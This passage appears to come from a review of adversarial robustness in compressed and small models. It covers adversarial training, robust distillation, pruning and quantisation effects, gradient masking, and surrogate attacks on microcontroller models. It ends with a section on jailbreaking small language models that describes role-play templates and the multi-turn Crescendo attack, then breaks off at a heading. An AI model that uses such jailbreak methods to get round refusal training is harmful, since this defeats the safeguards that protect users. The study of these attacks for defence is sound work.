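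Size alone helped on some tasks and not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. The differences between sizes were generally smaller in the Qwen2.5 family, which Howe and colleagues think may be due to its enormous training dataset. (Size did help consistently in their one test of refusals, but those models had also had safety training.)

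They then trained the classifiers adversarially in rounds, adding 200 newly attacked texts to a pool each time. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. This worked for small models as well as large ones. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness but more computation in total, because each round took more. A developer with a small budget could therefore make a small model more robust than a large one.

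Larger models' advantage was clearest when the attack changed. After training models against attack tokens at the end of the text, Howe and colleagues moved the tokens to a point 90% of the way through it. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly with further training or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted the attack when the tokens came at the start. This matters because device makers have to choose the training attacks before knowing what real attackers will try.

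Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation attackers and defenders need. At every model size they studied, if the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore a 2% success rate with less than double the computation, so the attacker gained if both sides doubled. The balance shifted towards the defender as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest, by extrapolation, that sufficiently large models might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. Attackers have a further advantage against small models because each query and gradient takes less computation.

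### Robust distillation

If large models are better at learning to resist attacks, one remedy is to train a large "teacher" model first and pass its robustness on to a small "student". Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, tried this on CIFAR-10 with MobileNetV2 as the student. One of their teachers was a WideResNet with 46.2 million parameters, 20 times as many as the student.

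Their baselines show that the gap between large and small networks depends heavily on the training method. With standard adversarial training, the smaller MobileNetV2 kept 46.9% accuracy under PGD, slightly more than the WideResNet's 45.8%. TRADES is a variant that penalises any difference between a model's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of a picture. With it, the WideResNet made better use of its capacity and reached 56.6%, while MobileNetV2 reached only 44.8%.

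Ordinary distillation did not reliably pass robustness from teacher to student. A ResNet-18 teacher with 44.5% adversarial accuracy produced a student with 38.2%, even though the student saw only clean images in training. An adversarially trained WideResNet teacher with almost the same robustness produced a student with 5.5%. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, adversarial accuracy fell from 28.4% for the teacher to 1.3% for the student.

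Goldblum and colleagues therefore combined distillation with adversarial training. Their method, ARD, minimises

α t² · KL( S(x + δ), T(x) ) + (1 − α) · L( S(x), y )

S and T are the outputs of the student and the teacher, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The temperature t softens the probabilities so that the less likely classes count for more. The student receives an attacked picture, x + δ, and is trained to reproduce the teacher's output for the clean one. The second term rewards correct outputs on clean pictures, but most of the experiments set α to 1, which removes it.

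The table gives results for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD, with training times on a single graphics card. The WideResNet trained with TRADES is the teacher in all three distillation rows. It had 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% adversarial accuracy.

| Training of MobileNetV2 | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 80.5% | 46.9% | 41.1 |
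| Ordinary distillation | 85.6% | 21.7% | 5.1 |
| ARD | 82.6% | 50.4% | 41.1 |
| Fast-ARD | 83.5% | 37.1% | 5.2 |

ARD improved on standard adversarial training in both kinds of accuracy and took the same time, not counting the time to train the teacher. Fast-ARD saves time by using each gradient computation twice, once to update the attack and once to update the weights. It is eight times faster, but its adversarial accuracy is 13 points lower. On CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 reached 27.6% with ARD, close to the teacher's 28.4%, compared with 22.8% with standard adversarial training.

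The student's robustness comes mainly from adversarial training rather than from a robust teacher. When Goldblum and colleagues used ARD with a WideResNet teacher trained without adversarial examples, the student still reached 42.5%. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) also concludes, from other research, that adversarial training is the source of robustness and that distillation is an efficient way to transfer it. No distillation method in these studies gives a small network strong resistance without adversarial examples at some stage.

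*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* describes a refinement of ARD called RSLAD. It removes the correct labels altogether and uses the robust teacher's probabilities instead, both to train the student and to create the adversarial examples:

(1 − α) · KL( S(x), T(x) ) + α · KL( S(x′), T(x) )

Here x′ is the image within ε of x for which the student's output differs most from the teacher's output for x. The probabilities have to come from a robust teacher. In a test with a ResNet-18 student, probabilities from an ordinary teacher lowered adversarial accuracy from 51.5% to 42.9%.

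*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* tests MobileNetV2 under AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy was 46.3% with standard adversarial training, 48.3% with ARD and 50.2% with RSLAD, compared with 53.1% for the WideResNet teacher. RSLAD therefore closed a little over half of the gap between the small network and its teacher. On CIFAR-100, with a larger teacher, it closed only about a quarter, raising MobileNetV2 from 24.7% to 26.1% while the teacher had 30.0%. RSLAD trains for 300 epochs and ARD for 200, but the extra training explains little of the improvement, since ARD gained only half a point when the researchers ran it for 300 epochs with a ResNet-18 student.

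All of these students also became less accurate on clean pictures as they gained robustness. MobileNetV2 classified 93.0% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly after ordinary training and 83.4% after RSLAD. A maker who expects few attacks may well find that loss too large.

Progress since then looks incremental. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (CARD; Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of at most 0.72 percentage points over strong earlier methods under AutoAttack. CARD passes information in both directions between teacher and student. It trains a student in the usual way, freezes it, uses its predictions to refine the teacher, and then continues the student's training under the improved teacher. Because the student's mistakes could make the teacher worse, CARD first alters each picture slightly to lower the student's loss, which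 is the reverse of an attack, and gives the teacher the student's prediction for that easier version. The method improved robustness in most of the reported tests but added two stages of training.

### Adversarial fine-tuning after compression

A maker who already has a compressed model may not want to retrain it from scratch. In *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) tested a shortcut. They trained models normally, compressed each one by either quantising it to 8 bits or removing 80% of it with structured pruning, and then trained it on adversarial examples for only three epochs.

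On CIFAR-10, full adversarial training took about 118 minutes, while fine-tuning took about 14 minutes for an uncompressed model and about 10 for a compressed one. A quantised WideResNet was also about as robust as an uncompressed one after full adversarial training, with 20.8% and 20.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy was 5 points higher.

But 20% is a low standard. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* reports more than twice that figure for the much smaller MobileNetV2, using standard adversarial training with the same ε and attack. Thorsteinsson and colleagues trained their full models for only 20 epochs with a basic optimiser, so their shortcut has matched a weak version of adversarial training. Both approaches did badly on harder datasets. For WideResNet on CIFAR-100, full adversarial training produced 3.1% adversarial accuracy, fine-tuning after quantisation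 4.1% and fine-tuning after pruning 11.9%. Thorsteinsson and colleagues acknowledge that the training on these datasets was not optimal.

Engineers often fine-tune a compressed model on ordinary data to recover lost accuracy. When Thorsteinsson and colleagues did this to a robust, quantised ResNet-18 in one of their smaller tests, its clean accuracy rose from 85.6% to 90.8%, but its adversarial accuracy fell from 58.1% to 4.0%. Somebody who checked only clean accuracy would miss this loss of protection. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples instead kept adversarial accuracy at 57.2%.

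### Pruning with robustness as the goal

Ordinary pruning keeps the weights that matter most for accuracy on clean inputs, and these may not be the ones that matter under attack. *HYDRA* (2020) learns which weights to keep during training. It gives each weight an importance score, and the network makes its predictions using only the k weights with the highest scores. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the loss on adversarial examples, so the weights it keeps are those that help the network resist attack. At high pruning ratios, training from random scores was slow and gave poor results, so the method starts with scores proportional to the original weights.

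In one experiment, the researchers applied this procedure to networks that had received only ordinary training, and did not adjust the remaining weights afterwards. They found robust sub-networks inside these non-robust networks. This seems to complicate the idea that robustness simply requires more parameters, but it does not refute the capacity argument, because the search still began with a large network.

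Every update to the scores in this pruning method needs new adversarial examples, so an epoch takes about as much computation as an epoch of adversarial training. The method also prunes individual weights, so the pruned network usually needs specialised hardware to run efficiently. Goldblum and colleagues add that pruning keeps the basic design of the original network, while distillation lets an engineer move to an architecture made for small devices.

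In *Lightweight Neural Networks for Adversarial Defense*, Yadulla, Konda and colleagues propose a method for edge devices that combines pruning and distillation. It removes more filters from layers whose predictions are close to the network's final output, then distils from a robust teacher, leaving out any training image the teacher gets wrong. They claim better robustness than other pruning methods for the same amount of computation. However, their abstract lists CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the test data, while their description of the experiments lists Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, so the claim deserves little weight until someone reproduces it.

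### Filtering the input

Other defences alter the model's input rather than the model itself. An adversarial change consists of many tiny adjustments, so blurring or compressing a picture might destroy the adjustments while leaving the object recognisable. These filters suit small devices because they need no retraining and take less than a millisecond per picture.

Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, point out that the best-known tests of such filters used large conventional networks. They compared ResNet50 with MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, two networks popular on edge devices that use channel-by-channel (depthwise-separable) convolutions. They attacked 500 pictures with FGSM and tried six defences: blurring, JPEG compression, a median filter, fewer brightness levels, shrinking and re-enlarging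 the picture, and blurring followed by JPEG compression.

At the smallest ε, the best filter for each model restored the correct answer on 52% of the pictures that the attack had changed for ResNet50, 26% for MobileNetV2 and 0.6% for EfficientNetB0. With stronger attacks, the figure for MobileNetV2 stayed below 9%. These figures are optimistic because FGSM is a weak attack and the attacker did not know about the filter.

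Mukta and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture rather than size, because EfficientNetB0 has more parameters than MobileNetV2 (5.3 million against 3.4 million) but did worse. Three networks are too few to establish this, and the experiment may have been flawed. A standard measure of image distortion gave the same value for EfficientNetB0 at every attack strength, and that value would normally mean changes of more than half the brightness range. Mukta and colleagues attribute it to the network's internal scaling of its input and exclude it from their analysis of image quality. If the scaling also affected the attack, the attack may have been much stronger than labelled, and no filter could have undone it.

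The transfer results between MobileNetV2 and ResNet50 are also odd. Adversarial examples made on either network fooled the other 100% of the time, even at the smallest ε, where direct attacks succeeded on 91% and 94% of pictures. Transferred examples normally work less well than direct ones. The result for MobileNetV2 is still a good reason to test a filter on the network that will use it. All three networks ran at full precision on ordinary processors, whereas Costa and Pinto tested defences on integer-only models for microcontrollers.

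The filters also lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy on clean pictures, by between 8 and 45 percentage points depending on the filter. Mukta and colleagues propose to exploit this by running the network twice, with and without the filter, and rejecting any picture for which the two outputs differ too much. They have not tested the idea, and their evidence does not support it. If filtering changes the output for clean pictures and leaves it mostly unchanged for attacked ones, as they argue, this rule would reject the clean pictures. It would also roughly double the computing time for every picture, a serious drawback on the devices it is meant for.

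## What pruning and quantisation do to adversarial robustness

The simplest way to test whether compression makes a model more vulnerable is to run the same attacks on the compressed model and the full-size original. Researchers have done this many times since about 2017, with conflicting results.

*Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) reviews the evidence on pruning and quantisation. Quantisation without adversarial training lowered robustness in one study and raised it in another. Pruning lowered it in two studies and raised it in two. Much of the conflict seems to come from how the researchers ran their experiments.

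### Why the studies disagree

In both studies where pruning improved robustness, the network was retrained afterwards, and Pavlitska and colleagues observed that most pruned networks were more robust with retraining than without it. But retraining also gives the pruned network extra training that the original network did not get, so pruning itself may explain only part of the improvement. In one of the two studies, this extra training used artificially varied pictures. The kind of retraining also matters, since Thorsteinsson and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary pictures can undo adversarial training.

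The degree of pruning also matters. In one of the favourable studies, removing weights made networks more robust up to a threshold and less robust beyond it. Pavlitska and colleagues found that, beyond such thresholds, robustness fairly consistently falls before clean accuracy does. A manufacturer who keeps pruning until clean accuracy starts to drop may therefore have lost robustness already. One exception is an early study in which an adversarially trained network that had lost 80% to 94% of its weights was more robust than its parent but less accurate on clean images. The study was never published because the evidence was too thin.

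The strength of the attack also matters. Neither of the studies in which pruning helped reported results for PGD. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019), the study in which plain quantisation did harm, tested a wide residual network for CIFAR-10 against FGSM at ε = 8/255. The full-precision network kept 39.3% accuracy, the 5-bit version 30.2% and the 4-bit version 19.0%, although clean accuracy fell by less than one point. In another of the paper's tests, however, PGD with the same ε reduced the full-precision network to 1%. No compressed version could do much worse than that, so this robustness gap matters only if the attacker stops after a single step.

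Researchers also compare pruned networks with different baselines. Two studies in the review compared them with compact networks of the same size and found the pruned ones much more robust. A pruned network can be much more robust than a small network trained from scratch and still be less robust than the network it was pruned from. The comparison at equal size is more useful to a manufacturer with a fixed amount of memory. One of these studies found that removing individual weights preserved robustness best and removing whole filters preserved it worst, but edge devices usually need whole filters removed to run faster.

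### How rounding absorbs or enlarges a change

Quantisation can erase an attacker's change or make it bigger. Suppose a network rounds its activations (the intermediate values it computes for each input) to the nearest 0.1. If an attack raises an activation from 0.52 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5 and the change disappears. But if the attack raises an activation from 0.54 to 0.56, the rounded value moves from 0.5 to 0.6, so a change of 0.02 becomes a change of 0.1.

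If the activations were spread evenly between the rounding points, one in five would jump like this and the average change would still be 0.02. Rounding would then concentrate the same total disturbance in fewer, larger changes.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect in a real network by running 128 images and their attacked versions through the first layer and comparing the activations before and after rounding to 3 bits. Rounding brought the clean and attacked activations closer together when the attack changed pixels by up to about 3 brightness levels out of 255, but pushed them further apart when the changes were larger.

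A small ε doesn't guarantee that rounding will help, because each layer can amplify the disturbance it receives from the layer before. A change small enough for the first layer to absorb may be far too large by the tenth. Lin and colleagues saw this growth in a second network too, and it was worse with fewer bits.

Their remedy is a training penalty that discourages each layer from amplifying changes. With the penalty, a 5-bit network kept 51.8% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 49.1% for a full-precision network trained the same way. The protection was weak against PGD, a better attack. A 1-bit network with a stronger penalty kept 53% accuracy under FGSM but only 4% under PGD.

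### Gradient masking

Rounding also interferes with gradient-based attacks. On a graph, a rounding function looks like a staircase. Its slope is zero on every step and undefined at every jump, so the exact gradient gives an attacker no useful direction.

A hypothetical model with a single input x computes the score 2x − 1.1 and answers correctly as long as the score is positive. At x = 0.62 the score is 0.14. The slope is 2 everywhere, so an attacker can use it to work out that lowering x lowers the score, and the model answers incorrectly once x drops below 0.55.

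Now suppose a quantised version first rounds x to the nearest 0.1. At x = 0.62 its score is 2 × 0.6 − 1.1 = 0.1. An attacker who estimates the slope by trying 0.619 and 0.621 gets 0.1 both times, which suggests a slope of zero. At x = 0.6495 the same test uses 0.6485 and 0.6505, which round to 0.6 and 0.7 and give scores of 0.1 and 0.3. The estimated slope is then 0.2 / 0.002 = 100, fifty times the true slope.

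But the quantised model also gives the wrong answer once x drops below 0.55, because x then rounds to 0.5 and the score becomes −0.1. It is exactly as easy to fool as the original. An attacker who has the original can use it to find which way to change x, then lower x to 0.54 and fool both models. The quantised model only appears to be more resistant, an effect called gradient masking.

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, traced the problem to the activations. They trained 1- to 4-bit versions of a CIFAR-10 network, quantising only the weights in some and both weights and activations in others. They then attacked the networks with ZOO, which estimates slopes from small trial changes to the input. ZOO reduced accuracy to 0% on the full-precision network and on every version with only quantised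 weights. When the activations were quantised too, the 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks kept 83%, 76% and 73% accuracy.

These three networks were not robust, and the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced their accuracy to between 5% and 9%. The attack got past the step-shaped rounding function with a straight-through estimator, a technique from quantisation-aware training that treats rounding as if it had a slope of 1 when calculating gradients. The resulting gradient is inexact but points in a useful direction.

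When a normally weaker attack does more damage than a stronger one, it is a sign of gradient masking. Lin and colleagues saw this when they reproduced an earlier defence that combined adversarial training with 2-bit activations. Under white-box PGD, the defended network kept 71.0% accuracy, compared with 50.5% for an adversarially trained network at full precision. Examples transferred from a different network are normally a weaker attack, but they cut the defended network's accuracy to 61.6%. The full-precision network kept 65.6% against the same examples, so the defence had made the model slightly weaker.

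### Microcontroller models under ten attacks

Most of these early experiments used networks too large for a microcontroller, or bit widths that standard microcontroller software does not support. In 2024, Costa and Pinto tested models that run on such chips. One classifies CIFAR-10 pictures, one detects whether a person is in view (the Visual Wake Words task), and one sorts pictures of coffee plants into four disease classes. Costa and Pinto quantised the weights and activations of each model to 16 and 8 bits after training, which lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.8 points.

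They ran two grey-box and two black-box attacks on the quantised models, both directly and by transfer from the full-precision parent. They could run their six white-box attacks only by transfer. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under most of the attacks. Two attacks have two versions, one that limits the total size of the change (L2) and one that limits the largest change to any single value (L∞).

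| Attack | Access | Full precision, direct | 8-bit, direct | 8-bit, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Grey-box | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square, L2 | Grey-box | 47.3% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Square, L∞ | Grey-box | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary | Black-box | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | Black-box | 11.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |
| DeepFool | White-box | 6.6% | – | 78.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | White-box | 0.0% | – | 75.7% |
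| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | White-box | 0.0% | – | 5.6% |
| AutoAttack | White-box | 7.1% | – | 9.8% |

Against direct grey-box attacks, the 8-bit model looks much more robust than its parent. ZOO did not change its accuracy by even one percentage point. The two black-box attacks damaged both models about equally, but they distorted the pictures more when fooling the 8-bit one, about seven times as much in the case of the Boundary attack. Costa and Pinto concluded that 8-bit models are generally more robust, because quantisation leaves the average input further from the decision boundary. The extra distortion does not prove this, because an attack may change a picture more than it needs to, and a search that works less efficiently on a quantised model would produce the same figures.

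The last column gives reason to doubt the apparent robustness. The 8-bit model kept 82.3% accuracy when the L∞ Square attack ran on it directly, but 29.9% on adversarial examples transferred from its parent. Costa and Pinto recognised this as gradient masking. They also estimated the models' gradients and found that 88% of the entries were zero at 8 bits, compared with 70% at full precision.

They described transfer from parent to quantised copy as generally poor, but it varied greatly between attacks. DeepFool examples mostly failed on the 8-bit model, while AutoAttack examples worked nearly as well as on the parent. The size of the changes probably explains part of this difference. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that works, and on CIFAR-10 it altered each pixel value by about 0.001 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit picture are about 0.004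 apart, so rounding the picture would by itself erase most of such a change. AutoAttack changed each value by about 0.003, which is large enough for many of the changes to survive rounding. If this explanation is right, some of the 8-bit model's resistance does not come from its weights, and a centralised model that receives ordinary 8-bit image files would have it too.

Costa and Pinto offer a further explanation, that quantisation changes the gradient's direction. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two gradients that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity between the parent and its quantised versions was 0.99 for the coffee model but 0.00 for the other two models, even at 16 bits. The 0.00 figure is hard to reconcile with their own attacks, since AutoAttack examples generated on the CIFAR-10 parent reduced its 16-bit copy's accuracy to 8.0%.

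They also tried six defences, and counted a defence as successful if an attack lowered accuracy by less than 20 points. Four of the defences retrain the model before quantisation and need no extra computation on the device. Whenever one of these four protected the full-precision model, it also protected the quantised versions. Adversarial training with PGD and a later variant of it were the only two that consistently moved inputs further from the decision boundary, but adversarial training with PGD lowered the person detector's clean accuracy from 91% to 78%. None of the four stopped adversarial examples made on the full-precision model from working on the quantised copy.

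The other two defences are filters that clean up the input. They worked very well against small changes and poorly against large ones. One of them, Pixel Defend, is a neural network, and Costa and Pinto could run it only on the small CIFAR-10 images. Costa and Pinto tested both filters on examples made against undefended models, so an attacker who knew about the filter might do better.

### An attack through a surrogate

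The transferred attacks in that study relied on the full-precision parent, which an outsider may not have. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can succeed without access to the parent. They fed 50,000 images to an 8-bit CIFAR-10 model on a microcontroller and recorded the predicted class for each. They used these predictions to train a full-precision surrogate, starting from a large network pretrained to recognise everyday objects. The surrogate predicted the same class as the target for 82% to 84% of images.

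A surrogate of this kind has smooth gradients. Huckelberry and colleagues ran PGD on it with ε = 8/255 and passed the resulting images to the 8-bit model, whose accuracy fell by 47.3 points, from 85.3% to 38.0%. The best grey-box attack in Costa and Pinto's tests reduced accuracy by 19.7 points, even though it had more access to its target than this black-box attack. The surrogate mispredicted the target's output on roughly one image in six, but this did little to weaken the attack because it only needs the two models to have similar decision boundaries.

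The result undermines the conclusion that 8-bit models are more robust. Much of their resistance to grey-box attacks seems to have been gradient masking, which an attacker can avoid without seeing the model's weights or confidence scores. However, the experiment does not show that quantisation makes a model weaker, because the full-precision version was about as easy to fool. When Huckelberry and colleagues ran the same procedure against that version, its accuracy fell 44.6 points, from 84.8% to 40.2%.

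Huckelberry and colleagues nevertheless describe their attack as exploiting weaknesses specific to quantised hardware, because it outperforms the grey-box attacks on the 8-bit model and does worse than them on the full-precision one. But this only shows that masking disables the grey-box attacks. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) similarly claims that transferred attacks often succeed more against quantised models than against full-size ones. A 2.7-point difference in one test is weak support for that claim, and on the person detector PGD did slightly more damage to the full-precision version.

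The comparison with the grey-box attacks is also uneven, because Huckelberry and colleagues took those figures from Costa and Pinto's study, where the attacks had different limits. The L∞ version of the Square attack could change each value by about 0.01, a third of what PGD was allowed here. Two black-box attacks in the older study reduced the 8-bit model's accuracy by 81.0 and 74.5 points, far more than the new attack did. But they need thousands of queries for each picture, while the surrogate needs 50,000 queries once and can then produce any number of adversarial examples. This took 3.4 hours on the slowest of three test boards, compared with at least 67.8 hours for the Square attack.

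The attack worked much less well on the person detector, at best reducing its accuracy from 86.1% to 73.4%. The surrogate was only about 70% accurate on this task, where guessing gives 50%. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a two-class model has a simpler boundary, which an attacker must push inputs further to cross, and that its answers give a surrogate less information. Costa and Pinto's black-box attacks failed completely on this task, both at full precision and at 8 bits.

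The attacker in this scenario needs a lot of access. They have temporary physical possession of the device, bypass the camera and feed pictures straight into the chip's sensor connection. They read the answers from an output pin, or infer them from power use or network traffic. They also have a large collection of suitable pictures. In the CIFAR-10 test this was the target's own training set of 50,000 pictures, which is a generous assumption. Someone attacking a commercial doorbell would have to use public pictures of people, and the surrogate might well be worse.

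An attacker could try the same thing on a centralised model, since it requires only pictures and the model's answers. But the operator might notice the 50,000 queries, as with hosted intrusion detectors. Huckelberry and colleagues also suggest that a printed pattern or sticker could work on every device with the same model. They tested only digital pictures, and a printed pattern would have to work despite changes in light, angle and distance.

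### From the parent to the compressed copy

Many edge models are compressed versions of networks that anyone can download. If adversarial examples transfer from the original network to the compressed version, an attacker who recognises the original may not need to query the device.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantization Aware Attack*, tested whether adversarial examples transfer to quantised models, using ImageNet photographs and ε = 16/255, twice the usual perturbation limit. Examples made on a full-precision ResNet-18 fooled its 8-bit version 99.0% of the time and its 2-bit version 85.4% of the time. Transfer got worse with fewer bits, as earlier researchers had reported, but the loss was negligible at 8 bits, which is common on edge devices.

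Quantising the surrogate can even help the attacker. When Yang and colleagues used ResNet-34 to attack versions of ResNet-18 at various precisions, adversarial examples from a full-precision surrogate succeeded 85.7% of the time on average, compared with 93.5% for those from a 2-bit surrogate. This is useful to an attacker who has to guess both the target's architecture and its precision.

Adversarial examples also transfer to pruned copies. Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, removed 10% to 50% of the filters from four image classifiers and fine-tuned each one after every round of pruning. PGD examples made on the original models reduced their accuracy to 7% to 8%, and that of the pruned versions to 4% to 8%. When the researchers used a different rule to choose the filters, two lightly pruned networks kept about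 18% accuracy, which is still low. They concluded that pruning does not undermine robustness, but none of the original models had adversarial training, so they had very little robustness to lose.

### Compression in models that read brain signals

The most careful recent comparison comes from outside image recognition. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) studied networks that use electrical signals from the scalp to identify which of four movements a person is imagining, which designers of brain-computer interfaces want to run on small, low-power devices. They compressed two of these networks by pruning and by 8-bit quantisation, and repeated the training three times for each of nine people. They attacked every version directly with white-box PGD. The table shows the results at ε = 0.005.

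| Network | Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | Full precision | 57.4% | 22.8% |
| EEGNet | 50% of weights pruned | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| EEGNet | 8-bit, quantised after training | 57.4% | 22.6% |
| EEGNet | 70% of weights pruned | 26.0% | 24.0% |
| ShallowConvNet | Full precision | 57.7% | 42.4% |
| ShallowConvNet | 50% of weights pruned | 57.5% | 42.1% |
| ShallowConvNet | 8-bit, quantised after training | 57.6% | 42.1% |

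Compression made almost no difference to robustness as long as it preserved clean accuracy. The ShallowConvNet results are especially useful because the full-precision model kept a good deal of accuracy under attack, so a noticeable drop was possible, but compression did not cause one.

Adversarial accuracy can mislead on its own. Even before an attack, the 70% pruned EEGNet was only about as accurate as guessing among the four movements, which gives 25%. Yet it had the highest accuracy under attack of all the EEGNet versions and lost only 2 points to PGD.

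Rehman and Shafique also measured how well attacks transfer between versions, with a ratio they call transfer efficiency:

(clean accuracy − accuracy under transferred attack) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack)

If a model has 57% accuracy on clean data, 23% under direct attack and 25% under transferred examples, the ratio is (57 − 25) / (57 − 23), or 0.94. A value of 1 means that transferred examples reduce accuracy as much as direct ones. For attacks transferred between the full-precision and 8-bit versions of EEGNet, the ratio was above 0.99 in both directions. Between the full-precision and half-pruned versions, it was 0.96 in one direction and 0.93 in the other. Pruning therefore made transferred attacks slightly less effective, but it did not make the model harder to attack directly.

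The gradients fit this pattern. Their cosine similarity to the full-precision gradients was 0.998 after quantisation and 0.92 after pruning half the weights, whereas Costa and Pinto reported gradients of zero. The methods differed, as Rehman and Shafique simulated the 8-bit arithmetic in a way that lets an attacker compute gradients. Their test therefore avoids the masking that would hamper a direct attack on an integer-only chip. They also ran quantised models on a real edge board, and the results matched the simulation for 95% to 98% of inputs, both clean and attacked. However, the board still did some calculations at full precision, and the attacks altered the digital signal after processing rather than tampering with the electrodes.

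### When the parent is already robust

Ordinarily trained image classifiers have almost no robustness to strong attacks, so compressing them can't reduce it much. Starting with an adversarially trained model is a better test of whether compression reduces robustness.

In *The Effects of Compounded Model Size Reductions on Adversarial Robustness*, Austria, Begoli and Sadovnik (2025) of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States applied quantisation, pruning and clustering (which makes groups of weights share a single value) to models for small devices, separately and in combination. They tested the models with FGSM and PGD under adversarial training. The reductions generally lowered robustness, though some could help against small changes to the input. Combining methods did no more harm than using one alone, which is reassuring for engineers, who often need more than one to fit a model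 onto a chip.

Quantisation alone may reduce robustness only slightly. When Lin and colleagues gave a 2-bit network and a full-precision one the same adversarial training, the 2-bit network kept 48.9% accuracy under PGD and the full-precision one 50.5%. The 2-bit network's clean accuracy was also 4.5 points lower, so the attack itself reduced its accuracy no more than it reduced the full-precision network's. Costa and Pinto found that the protection gained from retraining remained after quantisation to 8 bits. Pruning seems riskier, particularly if engineers choose which weights to remove by clean accuracy alone or skip retraining.

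### Compression and natural corruption

Compression's effect on robustness to noise, blur and bad weather, which is separate from adversarial robustness, also depends on retraining. Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, compressed three image classifiers in 15 ways each and tested them on corrupted pictures. On both datasets, 69% of the compressed models made no more errors than the original. The best compressed ResNet-50 made about 23% fewer errors, but its accuracy on clean pictures also rose from 88% to 93%, so the extra training during compression probably helped. The worst compressed ResNet-50 made twice as many errors as the original, and its accuracy on clean pictures fell to 63%.

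Quantising a model without retraining can reduce its accuracy much more on degraded images than on clean ones. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) reduced the weights of the image classifier DeiT-small to 4 bits. Its accuracy fell by 0.9 points on clean photographs and by 5.6 points on photographs with severely reduced contrast. ResNet-50 lost only 0.15 points on one severe kind of noise, but its file shrank only from 98 MB to 91 MB, so the procedure had left most of that network at full precision.

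## Jailbreaks of small language models

Attacks can make a language model give harmful answers, such as instructions for fraud, as well as the wrong answers they cause in compressed image classifiers. The attacker may need only a carefully worded prompt. Small models are generally worse than large ones at refusing plain harmful requests, but the evidence on jailbreaks is mixed, partly because some small models cannot follow a complicated jailbreak well enough to produce what it asks for.

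### How models learn to refuse

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text of every kind, including harmful text, so developers then train it to refuse harmful requests. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used a typical two-step method in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt, and each update makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

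Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can weaken the safety a model gained from earlier fine-tuning. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of MiniCPM, a model with 2 billion parameters. The version with fine-tuning alone complied with 18.6% of plain harmful requests, and the version that also had DPO complied with 45.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the preference data rewarded helpfulness and contained too few refusals.

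A jailbreak template is text, such as a role-play in which the usual rules don't apply, that an attacker puts around a harmful request. The resulting prompt differs from most of the requests the model was trained to refuse, and the template's instructions make the model more likely to comply.

One small experiment suggests that templates leave refusal and compliance less distinct in some models than in others. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, recorded the internal activations of two models on 120 pairs of refusal and compliance examples and measured the distance between the two groups in standard deviations. Templates reduced this distance from 1.6 to 0.4 in Qwen2.5-0.5B (half a billion parameters) and from 6.8 to 4.0 in Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion), where the groups stayed well apart. The models also had different training, so size may not explain the difference.

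A jailbreak template can also be too difficult for a small model to follow. In Wang and colleagues' tests, MobiLlama-0.5B complied with 53% of plain harmful requests but only 1.4% under Crescendo, an attack that starts with a harmless conversation and steers it towards the request over several turns. MobiLlama's replies drifted off the subject. A larger model is likely to be better at recognising harmful requests, which makes it safer, but also better at following complicated jailbreaks, which makes it less safe.

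### Twelve models from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters

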